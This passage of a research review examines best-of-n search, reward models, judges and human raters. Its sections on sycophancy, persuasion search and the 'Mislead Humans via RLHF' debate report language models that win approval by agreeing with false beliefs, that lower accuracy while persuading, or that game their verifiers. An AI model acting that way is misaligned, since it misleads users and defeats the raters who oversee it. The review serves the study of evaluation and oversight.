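| 1 | 67.9 | |
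| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight verdicts, and some of it only makes up for the randomness the method needs. A single verdict with randomness turned off scored 69.9, only 1.1 points below 32 unfiltered verdicts.

Two of the four sets come from the PPE benchmark. One measures agreement with people, and the other measures agreement with an answer key. The table also includes an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model that the researchers built from the same base model.

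| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one verdict without randomness | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 verdicts | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered verdicts | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Ordinary reward model, one score | 68.3 | 66.7 |

The ordinary reward model did better on both, with a small fraction of the computation. DeepSeek-GRM had the higher overall average because it was much better on Reward Bench and RMB, the other two sets that Liu and colleagues used. The extra computation improved the judge, but these results don't show that it predicts human choices better than a model that uses less computation.

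### Comparing candidates one aspect at a time

Software can also deliberately vary the question it puts to the judge. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes a knockout among eight candidates, where the judge's answers to five prompts decide each match. Each prompt asks which candidate is better in one respect, such as logical soundness. The software asks each question twice, swapping the order of the candidates, and picks one of the two answers at random if they conflict. The candidate with more of the five votes advances. The seven matches take 70 verdicts.

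Guan and Du tested this method with three generating models on five kinds of task. It gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations, compared with using a reward model, choosing the most common answer, and using the same five prompts to judge each candidate separately.

They also replaced the five aspects with five verdicts on the general question of which solution was better. With GPT-5.2 writing the answers, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 82.7% to 69.3%. The score for choosing a chess move, which a chess engine graded in units of a pawn's value, fell from 1.98 to 1.52. Asking five different questions was therefore much more useful than asking one question five times, but some of the difference may come from better instructions, because the aspect prompts also specified a method of checking, such as going step by step.

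Users can add an aspect and give it more weight. On one mathematics test, adding a prompt that favoured concise solutions, at three times the normal weight, shortened the selected solutions by 13% for one generating model and 16% for another. Across the settings tested, accuracy fell by at most three problems. Someone choosing a letter of condolence could presumably favour warmth in the same way, without generating new letters. Guan and Du haven't tested summaries or long-form writing, or had people grade the results.

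### The limits of self-evaluation

In many of these systems, a model judges its own answers. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much extra computation can improve such judgments. If p is the chance that the judge scores a particular wrong answer at least as high as a particular right one, they split this error into two parts:

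p = p² + p × (1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. As the software averages more verdicts, p tends to move towards 0 or 1. The variance disappears in both cases, but the judge is wrong every time on the pairs where p ends up near 1.

SCORPIO, a method from Buvanesh and colleagues, divides the candidates into random groups of four, scores each group together, and repeats this with new groups. On mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method they tested. But with 128 candidates per problem, its accuracy averaged 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, across six settings that also included programming. They estimate that with enough computation, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error.

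Larger models have the same problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the same kind of limit. In a preliminary experiment, using a different model as the judge reduced the bias. All of these tasks had right answers, so the percentages don't apply directly to human preferences, but averaging also can't remove a judge's consistent preference for the wrong letter.

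### Does a better judge lead to better answers?

A more accurate judge doesn't always produce better results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. When one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, it became less accurate in all four settings. Yet models trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, separating answers that the true-or-false labels treated as equal. Ties also limit best-of-n, so search might benefit from such ratings too.

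The same researchers tested best-of-n directly. Selecting from 4 candidates improved the average grade by 7.8 points over a single answer, and selecting from 40 improved it by 17.2. However, language models supplied both the correct labels and the final grades. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is also closely related to one of the two judges, so any errors they share could count as improvements.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on this question. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly with one acceptable response and three unacceptable ones, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. It measures accuracy rather than agreement with human preferences, which the researchers considered too subjective for their purpose.

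They then tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection. One 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its choices was 0.87. Benchmark scores could therefore account for about three quarters of the variation in those results, so they are useful for ruling out poor reward models.

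But a correlation measured with 16 candidates is weak evidence about searches with hundreds, which far more often return an output from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking. Two reward models could do equally well with 16 candidates even if one was badly wrong about the outputs in its top 1%. The benchmark is unlikely to reveal this, because its four responses weren't selected by a large search.

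The correlation was also measured with a single generating model and mostly on tests with right answers. When Guan and Du used the reward model that topped the RewardBench 2 table to choose GPT-5.2's chess moves, it scored 1.67, worse than the 1.87 from taking the most common move. Malik and colleagues themselves found that benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well reinforcement learning worked, particularly when the reward model and the model being trained came from different base models.

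### Labelling the outputs that search selects

New human labels might remove a reward model's bias where more computation can't, provided they cover the outputs where the bias does harm. According to a theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), errors among high-reward outputs do by far the most damage. Results can look acceptable when optimisation is light, then collapse as it gets stronger.

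When people compare random pairs of outputs, both outputs come from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking in only about one pair in 10,000. When they instead compare the winners of two separate best-of-64 searches for the same request, both come from the top 1% in about 2,250 pairs in 10,000. These comparisons show which of the reward model's highest-scoring outputs people prefer. Lightman and colleagues applied the same principle by mainly showing labellers high-scoring wrong solutions. A retrained reward model will give its highest scores to different outputs, so developers would need to repeat the search and the labelling.

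A different design is to have a person pick the best of n candidates and then pair the winner with another output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive what a reward model learns from such pairs. If the rejected output is a fresh random sample, and the supply of pairs is unlimited, the learned score of an output with true rank u is approximately

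(n − 1) × log u + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the logarithm of how much more likely best-of-n makes that output. The scores rank every output correctly, so best-of-n would work perfectly with them. But the gaps between scores reflect only rank, and they grow with n. The gap between ranks 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.59 for n = 2 and 8.8 for n = 16, so soft best-of-n with the same λ would be much greedier with the second reward model.

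The choice of rejected output matters most for outputs ranked near the top. With n = 16, the gap between ranks 0.99 and 0.999 is only 0.14, so a small estimation error could reverse their order. If the rejected output is the worst of a separate set of 16, log u becomes log(u / (1 − u)), and the gap grows to about 35.

Larger gaps make the order easier to learn. But when n is large, almost every pair contains an excellent output and a much weaker one, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons between outputs of similar quality. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher with n = 2 than with n = 8. With few pairs, a larger n did better.

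Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large n when human labels are scarce. In their test on general instructions, with an existing reward model in place of people, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave about the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2. But picking the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 choices would take 30,720, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with n = 2. Pukdee and colleagues argue that picking the best of n takes only about log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout. A large n saves labellers' time only if they can pick the best of 16 in less than four times as long as it takes to compare two, which may be possible with images but is unlikely with letters.

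The derivation also assumes that whoever picks the winner always picks the best candidate. If developers save time by letting the current reward model choose, the new one will learn the old one's mistakes.

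## When the raters themselves are mistaken

New labels can correct a reward model only where the raters are right. Suppose someone with a cold asks whether to take antibiotics, which don't work against the viruses that cause colds. One of the sixteen candidates recommends them fluently and cites a clinical trial that never took place. A rater who has only a minute may prefer that answer, even though they would reject it after an hour of checking.

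Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish a reward model's score, the verdict of a person with limited time, and correctness as experts without a time limit would establish it. Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment concerned only the gap between score and verdict. A perfect reward model would close that gap by predicting every verdict, including the one in favour of antibiotics, but the gap between the verdict and what the rater would want with full information would remain.

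More votes can't correct a mistake that most raters share. How much this matters depends on the request. Raters can see nearly everything that matters in a letter of condolence, but much less of what matters in medical advice or a long program.

### Does more search find more hidden flaws?

The argument that search makes the problem worse has three premises:

1. Raters see only part of what matters.
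2. Some answers look better than they are.
3. Search returns the answer that it expects to get the best verdict.

A larger search will more often return an answer that looks better than it is. If one candidate in 20 is a convincing falsehood that raters prefer to everything else, the search returns such a falsehood 5% of the time with a single sample, 56% of the time with best-of-16, and 96% of the time with best-of-64.

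In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to research online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority ratings, from an average of 5.5 people per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If people had made independent errors and every sentence had been equally difficult, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters evidently tended to be wrong about the same sentences.

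The third premise describes best-of-n, and the second is true of at least some answers, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one candidate in 20 is exceptionally clear and correct, and raters prefer it to everything else. By the same calculation, best-of-64 returns such an answer 96% of the time. The conclusion depends on whether the answers that get the best verdicts also tend to be worse in ways that raters can't see.

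A simple model shows how much worse they would have to be. Let an answer's true quality be the sum of a visible part, which alone determines the verdict, and a hidden part. If the two are jointly normally distributed and the visible part has a standard deviation of 1, the average gain in true quality from best-of-n is

gain in the visible part × (1 + ρ × s)

where s is the standard deviation of the hidden part and ρ is its correlation with the visible part. Best-of-16 improves the visible part by 1.77 on average.

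| How the two parts are related | s | ρ | Gain in true quality from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go together | 1 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| They are unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1.77 |
| They conflict somewhat | 1 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| They conflict strongly, and the hidden part varies more | 2 | −0.75 | −0.88 |

Search therefore helps on average even if raters cannot see half of the variation in quality. In this model, it does harm only if the hidden part of quality varies more than the visible part and is strongly negatively correlated with it. For many requests the two parts probably rise together, since a model that has the facts right can often explain them more clearly. They conflict when raters reward something that reduces accuracy, such as agreement with a user who is wrong.

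### Sycophancy under best-of-n

Output is sycophantic if it wins approval by matching what users believe instead of what is true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people and reward models resist sycophancy, using 266 common misconceptions. The researchers sorted these into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated each one to be true. For each misconception, a user stated it and asked for a comment, and the researchers prepared three replies: a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that agreed with the user convincingly.

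Five crowdworkers compared the explained correction with the sycophantic reply for each misconception. They could not look anything up, and they were not the people who held the belief. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the sycophantic reply above the plain correction 95% of the time and, for the hardest misconceptions, above even the explained correction 45% of the time.

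The comparison favoured the sycophantic replies because the researchers had used a related reward model to select each one from 4,096 candidates. They wrote the plain corrections by hand and do not describe a similar search for the corrections that came with explanations. The results therefore show how well judges resist a highly polished falsehood, but not how often an ordinary search would produce one.

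Sharma and colleagues ran best-of-n with the Claude 2 reward model on candidates from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. Selection made the replies more truthful overall. But with 4,096 candidates, about 75% of the selected replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful reply lowered this only to about 25%, presumably because the remaining pools contained no truthful reply. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the pool contained a truthful reply but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

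They also searched among up to 32 candidates from the same model without that instruction. Best-of-n reduced two forms of sycophancy: giving way to a user's mistaken suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, best-of-n selected less sycophantic replies than it did with the unmodified reward model. During reinforcement learning with the Claude 2 reward model, however, the model repeated users' mistakes about poets more often. Evidence that training increases sycophancy therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of search.

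Search with a flawed reward model made replies more truthful here, but much less so than search with a better judge would have. The experiments don't show how much of the shortfall came from the raters. The reward model may have reproduced their mistakes or failed to predict their choices, and its training data also included AI judgments about harmlessness.

### How much do raters reward agreement?

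Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and then measured how well each feature predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but crowdworkers were also more likely to choose the more truthful response. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

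Sometimes a response is right to agree with the user, because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, so had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They examined HH-RLHF, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

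| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | How often the more agreeable response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was modest, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims in Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 14.2 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was larger, at 23.4 points. The difference was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable response, by 2.3 points.

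These results are strong evidence against the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. The risk to a search depends on who labeled the data and what kinds of claims they saw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could also learn to reward agreement in general. It could then give high scores to agreement with false claims. Even a small bonus for agreement can decide which candidate a search picks when the candidates are otherwise nearly equal.

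A prompted judge can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. This was a training experiment, but the same instructions could guide a judge in best-of-n.

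### Selecting replies for persuasiveness

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) searched for replies that would change people's minds, then checked how accurate the replies were. Adults in the UK discussed a political issue with a language model for two to ten turns. They rated their agreement with a position on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

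The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the model talking to the participant produced at least 12 candidate replies in one study and 20 in another, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This is best-of-n applied one turn at a time, with a reward model trained on changes of opinion instead of judgments of quality.

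With two open-weight Llama models, selection moved opinions an extra 2.32 points towards the model's assigned position. For the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, the total effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. With models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, selection added only 0.63 points on average. It made no significant difference in the study with 12 candidates and added 0.80 points in the one with 20. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference.

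These figures are for selection alone, since the researchers measured the effects of prompting and fine-tuning separately. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Selection also added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation with the Llama models. Across all conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors may therefore have been a by-product of including more facts. It is easier for a participant to see that a reply contains many facts than to see that some of them are wrong.

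*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured how judges' accuracy changes as this kind of search gets larger. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. A language model with access to the story argued for one of the answers, which was right half the time. Best-of-n selected the arguments that another model predicted would be most persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell as n grew, because search strengthened the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones.

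The result was the opposite when two advisers argued for opposing answers, with more persuasive debaters leading to more accurate verdicts. Some of the difference in persuasiveness, though, came from better models rather than more search. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

The single-adviser result supports the argument against search, but the experiment's design made harm more likely. An adviser that has to defend a wrong answer can't switch to the right one, however many candidates it produces. An ordinary best-of-n pool may contain both answers, and if the true one is easier to defend, search may find it. The debates also relied on software that checked whether quotations came from the story, so judges could verify part of what they were told.

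It is less clear whether training teaches models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues reported that after reinforcement learning, the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers to reading questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims, so the reported figures are weak evidence even about training.

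### Critiques for raters

If raters miss hidden flaws, developers can give them more time, better tools or written criticism of each answer. Extra time alone is expensive and not always enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors took about 50 minutes per answer and still missed many bugs. At that pace, reviewing sixteen candidates would take over 13 hours, so such careful review is more practical for labelling training data than for judging the candidates for each request.

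McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code for raters to read. To create most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded them, and then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. A reward model learned from their ratings, which were better informed than an ordinary rater's.

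CriticGPT uses that reward model in a form of beam search:

1. The software makes the model start a critique by quoting part of the code, and samples four versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The model extends each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 critiques in total.
4. The software returns the critique with the highest value of

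reward model score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages)

A larger length bonus leads to longer critiques, which catch more real problems but also contain more false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on code with bugs that raters had already found in ordinary work. Other contractors preferred reviews written with its help to unaided reviews about 60% of the time. The assisted reviews covered serious problems more completely than unaided ones but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than the critiques CriticGPT wrote alone. The researchers did not establish which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training labels.

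A version of the critic without search also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critique identified a problem, a second rater who read it lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The difference probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged and some raters may have believed a false alarm.

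An experiment in the paper's appendix bears more directly on search. The researchers sampled many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair without running the code. Giving them a critique of each solution did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed because finding the solutions had taken much more computation than writing the critiques. They used an early critic without search, so a stronger one might succeed. Still, the result suggests that as search uses more computation, criticism may have to use more too.

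### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Researchers later tested what an assistant should show raters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They showed different parts of this output to separate groups of raters and focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about.

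Unaided raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% correctly, and this was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the overall benefit disappeared. Showing raters two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, unlike in Khan and colleagues' debates, perhaps because raters ignored the arguments.

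Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using the majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence. This method was right for 91.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

The benefit of assistance did not last. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, their individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence levels made them less accurate. Practice may help as much as assistance, at least for a task as well defined as checking a sentence.

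*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern on 122 items about which an AI system had low confidence. One form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points (not statistically significant) when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help judges who know that an AI system is usually, but not always, correct.

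## What people prefer when they grade the results of search

Most experiments on search grade the results with an answer key or a reward model. When people grade them, the outcome depends on what they compare the results with, how the experiment treats ties, and how many items it covers.

### One search, three baselines

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared the output of a single search with three baselines, counting ties as half a win. Their largest model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, looked up questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and wrote answers that cited quotations from web pages. A reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons then chose the best of 64 answers.

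| Compared with | People preferred best-of-64 |
|---|---|
| One answer from the same model | 68% |
| Answers that contractors wrote using the same browser | 56% |
| The highest-voted answer on Reddit | 69% |

The first row measures the effect of search alone. The other two also depend on how good the model was to begin with and how good the opponent was.

The Reddit comparison is the least reliable. The researchers removed the references from the model's answers and hired new raters, who received only brief instructions. But the model's style still differed from that of Reddit users, so raters may have recognized its answers. Nakano and colleagues trust the 56% more because both sides wrote in a similar style and gave references that raters could check.

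Best-of-64 should beat a single sample 98.5% of the time when scored by the reward model. Human raters preferred it only 68% of the time, because the reward model makes mistakes and raters are inconsistent. If these raters chose correctly 84% of the time, as in the earlier example, the real win rate would be about 76%.

Reinforcement learning with the same reward model had a win rate of 58% against the original model, and combining it with best-of-64 added little. The paper names 35 contractors who wrote answers or compared them. Its error bars show one standard error, so they are about half as wide as 95% intervals.

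### Searching over feedback and edits

Best-of-n chooses among its candidates but can't improve them. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that also revises its candidates. One model writes a draft, a second comments on it, and a third edits the draft to follow the comments. The commenting and editing models learned from human annotators, some of whom wrote a few sentences about how helpful a response was, while others edited responses to follow those comments. More than 7,000 annotators took part in the project.

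The search can produce more drafts, more comments or more edits, and a reward model picks the final answer when there are several. Many comments only describe or praise the draft, so the software generates 64 and ranks them by how often they contain words such as "however" and "lack" to get about 16 useful ones.

The table gives scores on Arena Hard, an automatically graded set of difficult requests. A single answer from the model scored 85.0.

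| What the search increased from 2 to 16 | Score at 2 | Score at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in ordinary best-of-n | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Useful comments on one draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Edits of one draft | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| Drafts, each with comments and an edit | 89.0 | 90.2 |

The 95% intervals extend about 1.5 points either way, so the intervals for the two scores in each row overlap. Eight drafts, each with 16 useful comments, scored 91.0 and used about as many tokens as best-of-16. Using a different model to pick the final answer raised the score to 92.7.

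Wang and colleagues then ran a small human test on 50 other requests. For each request, three of the eight in-house annotators compared an answer from the fully scaled system with a single answer from the original model, shown in random order. The researchers left out six requests because at least one annotator considered both answers invalid. On the remaining 44, the annotators' average verdict favoured the search 16 times and the single answer 7 times, with 21 ties. Thirteen of the search's 16 wins were only slight.

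Counting ties as half a win, the win rate is 60%. Wang and colleagues give no confidence interval, but these counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Search probably helped, and the annotators mainly credited better facts, coherence and concision. However, the only baseline was a single answer, so we can't tell whether comments and edits are better than best-of-16 with the same compute. The annotators also judged only one setting, so there is no human evidence that 16 comments are better than two.

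### Searching for a better starting noise

Search works differently with pictures because most image models are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. Taking more steps improves the picture, but the benefit levels off after a few dozen. If the software adds no further randomness, the prompt and the starting noise determine the result, so searching for a better picture means searching for better starting noise.

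Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to do this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. The simplest is best-of-n, with a fresh noise pattern for each candidate. The second starts from one noise pattern, makes pictures from several slight variations of it, moves to the variation whose picture scores highest, and repeats. The third stops partway through, adds new noise to the unfinished picture in several ways, and continues from the most promising version.

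Search can raise the judge's score at the expense of qualities the score doesn't measure. In one experiment, a model drew objects from named categories, and best-of-n kept the pictures that a classifier most confidently placed in the right category. The chosen pictures were easier to recognise but less varied, because the classifier scored each picture separately and so didn't reward variety. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking", which is the same problem as over-optimisation in text.

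When the model draws from a written prompt, a search guided only by an aesthetic score may return an attractive picture of the wrong thing, because the score does not depend on the prompt. A search guided only by how well the picture matches the prompt may return an accurate but ugly one. Ma and colleagues tried combining several judges to avoid overfitting to any one of them. Their second search method also limits overfitting, because it changes the noise only slightly at each step.

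### Grading style and content separately

A human evaluation can detect this kind of trade-off if people judge looks and accuracy separately. Subramaniam, Katz and colleagues (2026) used separate judgments in *PreviewDiff* to evaluate a method that critiques images while the model is still generating them.

1. The software pauses partway through and turns the noisy image into a rough preview.
2. A language model that can read images scores the preview and describes errors, such as a missing object or the wrong number of animals.
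3. The software adds short correction notes to the prompt, puts back a little noise and continues in several branches.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring branches and repeats the process. At the end, it returns the finished picture with the highest score.

This is beam search with written criticism, and it also works for video. Early previews are blurry, but pausing early gave better results than pausing late because it left more time to correct the picture.

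Nine raters judged the results for 360 image prompts and 200 video prompts. For each prompt, they saw three outputs in random order, without the names of the methods. One came from PreviewDiff, one from best-of-n, and one from EvoSearch, which makes small random changes to promising noise patterns. The three methods had similar computing budgets. Raters chose the best output for style and the best for content, for a total of 10,080 choices.

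The graders chose PreviewDiff most often on both questions, for images and for video, and it also won head-to-head comparisons with each of the other methods. Its lead was larger for content than for style, which makes sense because its judge mainly checked for mismatches with the prompt. Compared with the other two searches, PreviewDiff improved accuracy without making the results look worse.

The researchers did not let raters declare a tie because raters would often have done so when judging style. If raters with no preference choose at random, the average result is the same as if each tie were split equally among the methods. But they may instead choose based on some trivial difference, which would make indifference look like a preference. The error bars also seem to reflect variation between raters more than variation between prompts, so they may understate how much the result could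 change with other prompts.

The human test did not include output produced without search, so it shows which search method people liked best, but not how much any method improved on a single sample.

The automatic scores suggest that the advantage may have come from the judge's written feedback. On a scale from 0 to 4, PreviewDiff averaged 2.29 for images, compared with 2.09 for best-of-n. Its average fell to 2.06 when the judge gave only numbers. But it barely fell when the researchers kept the feedback and stopped adding the notes to the prompt, and the paper doesn't explain how the feedback could help without them.

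### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

A developer can use the computation for training instead of search. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured how many images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it takes to match one from a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded images that passed an automatic check of their objects, counts, colours and positions.

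The test used 398 new prompts, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". People looked at one picture at a time, without knowing which model had made it, and marked each statement in a list taken from the prompt as true or false. They did not say which picture they preferred. A picture counted as correct only if every statement was true, so ties were impossible. Two researchers who had not helped design the study made nearly all the labels for these comparisons.

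The table compares a picture chosen from the base model's candidates with a single picture from the trained model. A single picture from the base model was correct for 58.0% of prompts.

| Who chose among the base model's pictures | n | Chosen picture correct | Trained model correct | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with 8 billion parameters | 16 | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 (−10.3 to −0.8) |
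| The same model, in a second test | 16 | 71.1% | 77.6% | −6.5 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| A version with 38 billion parameters | 16 | 75.4% | 77.6% | −2.3 (−7.0 to +2.5) |
| The "perfect picker" | 8 | 69.8% | 79.1% | −9.3 (−14.1 to −4.5) |
| The "perfect picker" | 32 | 74.4% | 79.1% | −4.8 (−9.5 to 0.0) |
| A person | 8 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0.0 (−4.5 to +4.5) |

The trained model's figure varies because each test used a new random picture for each prompt.

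The "perfect picker" is perfect only by the standards of two automatic graders. It returns the first picture that both graders accept, or the first picture in the pool if they accept none. The person also went through the pictures in order and stopped at the first correct one. With the same eight pictures, the person succeeded on 37 more prompts. For each of those prompts, the pool contained a correct picture, but the picker chose a wrong one because it relied on the automatic graders.

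This is a rare example of people judging results during the search itself. The labellers looked at only 1,225 pictures for 398 prompts, about three per prompt, because they could stop as soon as they found a correct one.

The comparison probably overstates how well the person did, though. The same labeller chose the picture and graded it, much as a reward model's choices score well when that model grades them. The base model also had up to eight chances to benefit from a mistaken "correct", compared with one for the trained model. The labellers finished this part six days after the rest, one day later than the study's plan allowed.

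Search and the trained model tied overall, but which did better depended heavily on the type of prompt. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, the trained model was correct 92.4% of the time, while a person choosing among eight pictures from the base model succeeded on only 51.9%. In the 38 failures, none of the eight pictures was correct, so a better judge could not have helped. On the other 319 prompts, a person needed only three pictures to match the trained model, and with eight succeeded 10 percentage points more often. Search did especially well on prompts that asked for particular numbers of two kinds of object. In the first test, best-of-16 was correct on 36.7% of these, compared with 18.3% for the trained model.

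With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model never solved, and the base model solved three that the trained model never solved. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 attempts at those 20 prompts, and it solved ten.

A developer may choose between search and training based on how much computation each takes. Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much computation per request as generating a single picture. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save as much computation as it used after about 134,000 requests.

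### Why automatic graders gave different answers

Bhatnagar had fixed the main test in advance, using two automatic graders, and they gave conflicting results. One was an object detector with rules for counts, colours and positions, and the other was a language model that could read images. On the pictures from the first human test, best-of-16 scored 10.8 points below the trained model with the detector and 0.5 points above it with the language model. With human graders, it scored 5.5 points below.

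| Pictures | Detector accepted | Language model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from best-of-16 | 78.9% | 95.0% |
| Correct, from the trained model | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Wrong, from best-of-16 | 13.6% | 34.7% |
| Wrong, from the trained model | 9.4% | 18.8% |

The detector rejected twice as many correct pictures from the search as from the trained model. Most of the difference came from its colour test. The detector resembled the automatic check used as the training reward, so the trained model may have learned to produce colours that are easy to classify with such tests.

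The language model's errors are a case of the winner's curse. A similar model had already chosen each best-of-16 picture over 15 others, so the wrong pictures it chose tended to contain mistakes that such models fail to detect. Using a language model from another family, or one four times as large, did not solve the problem.

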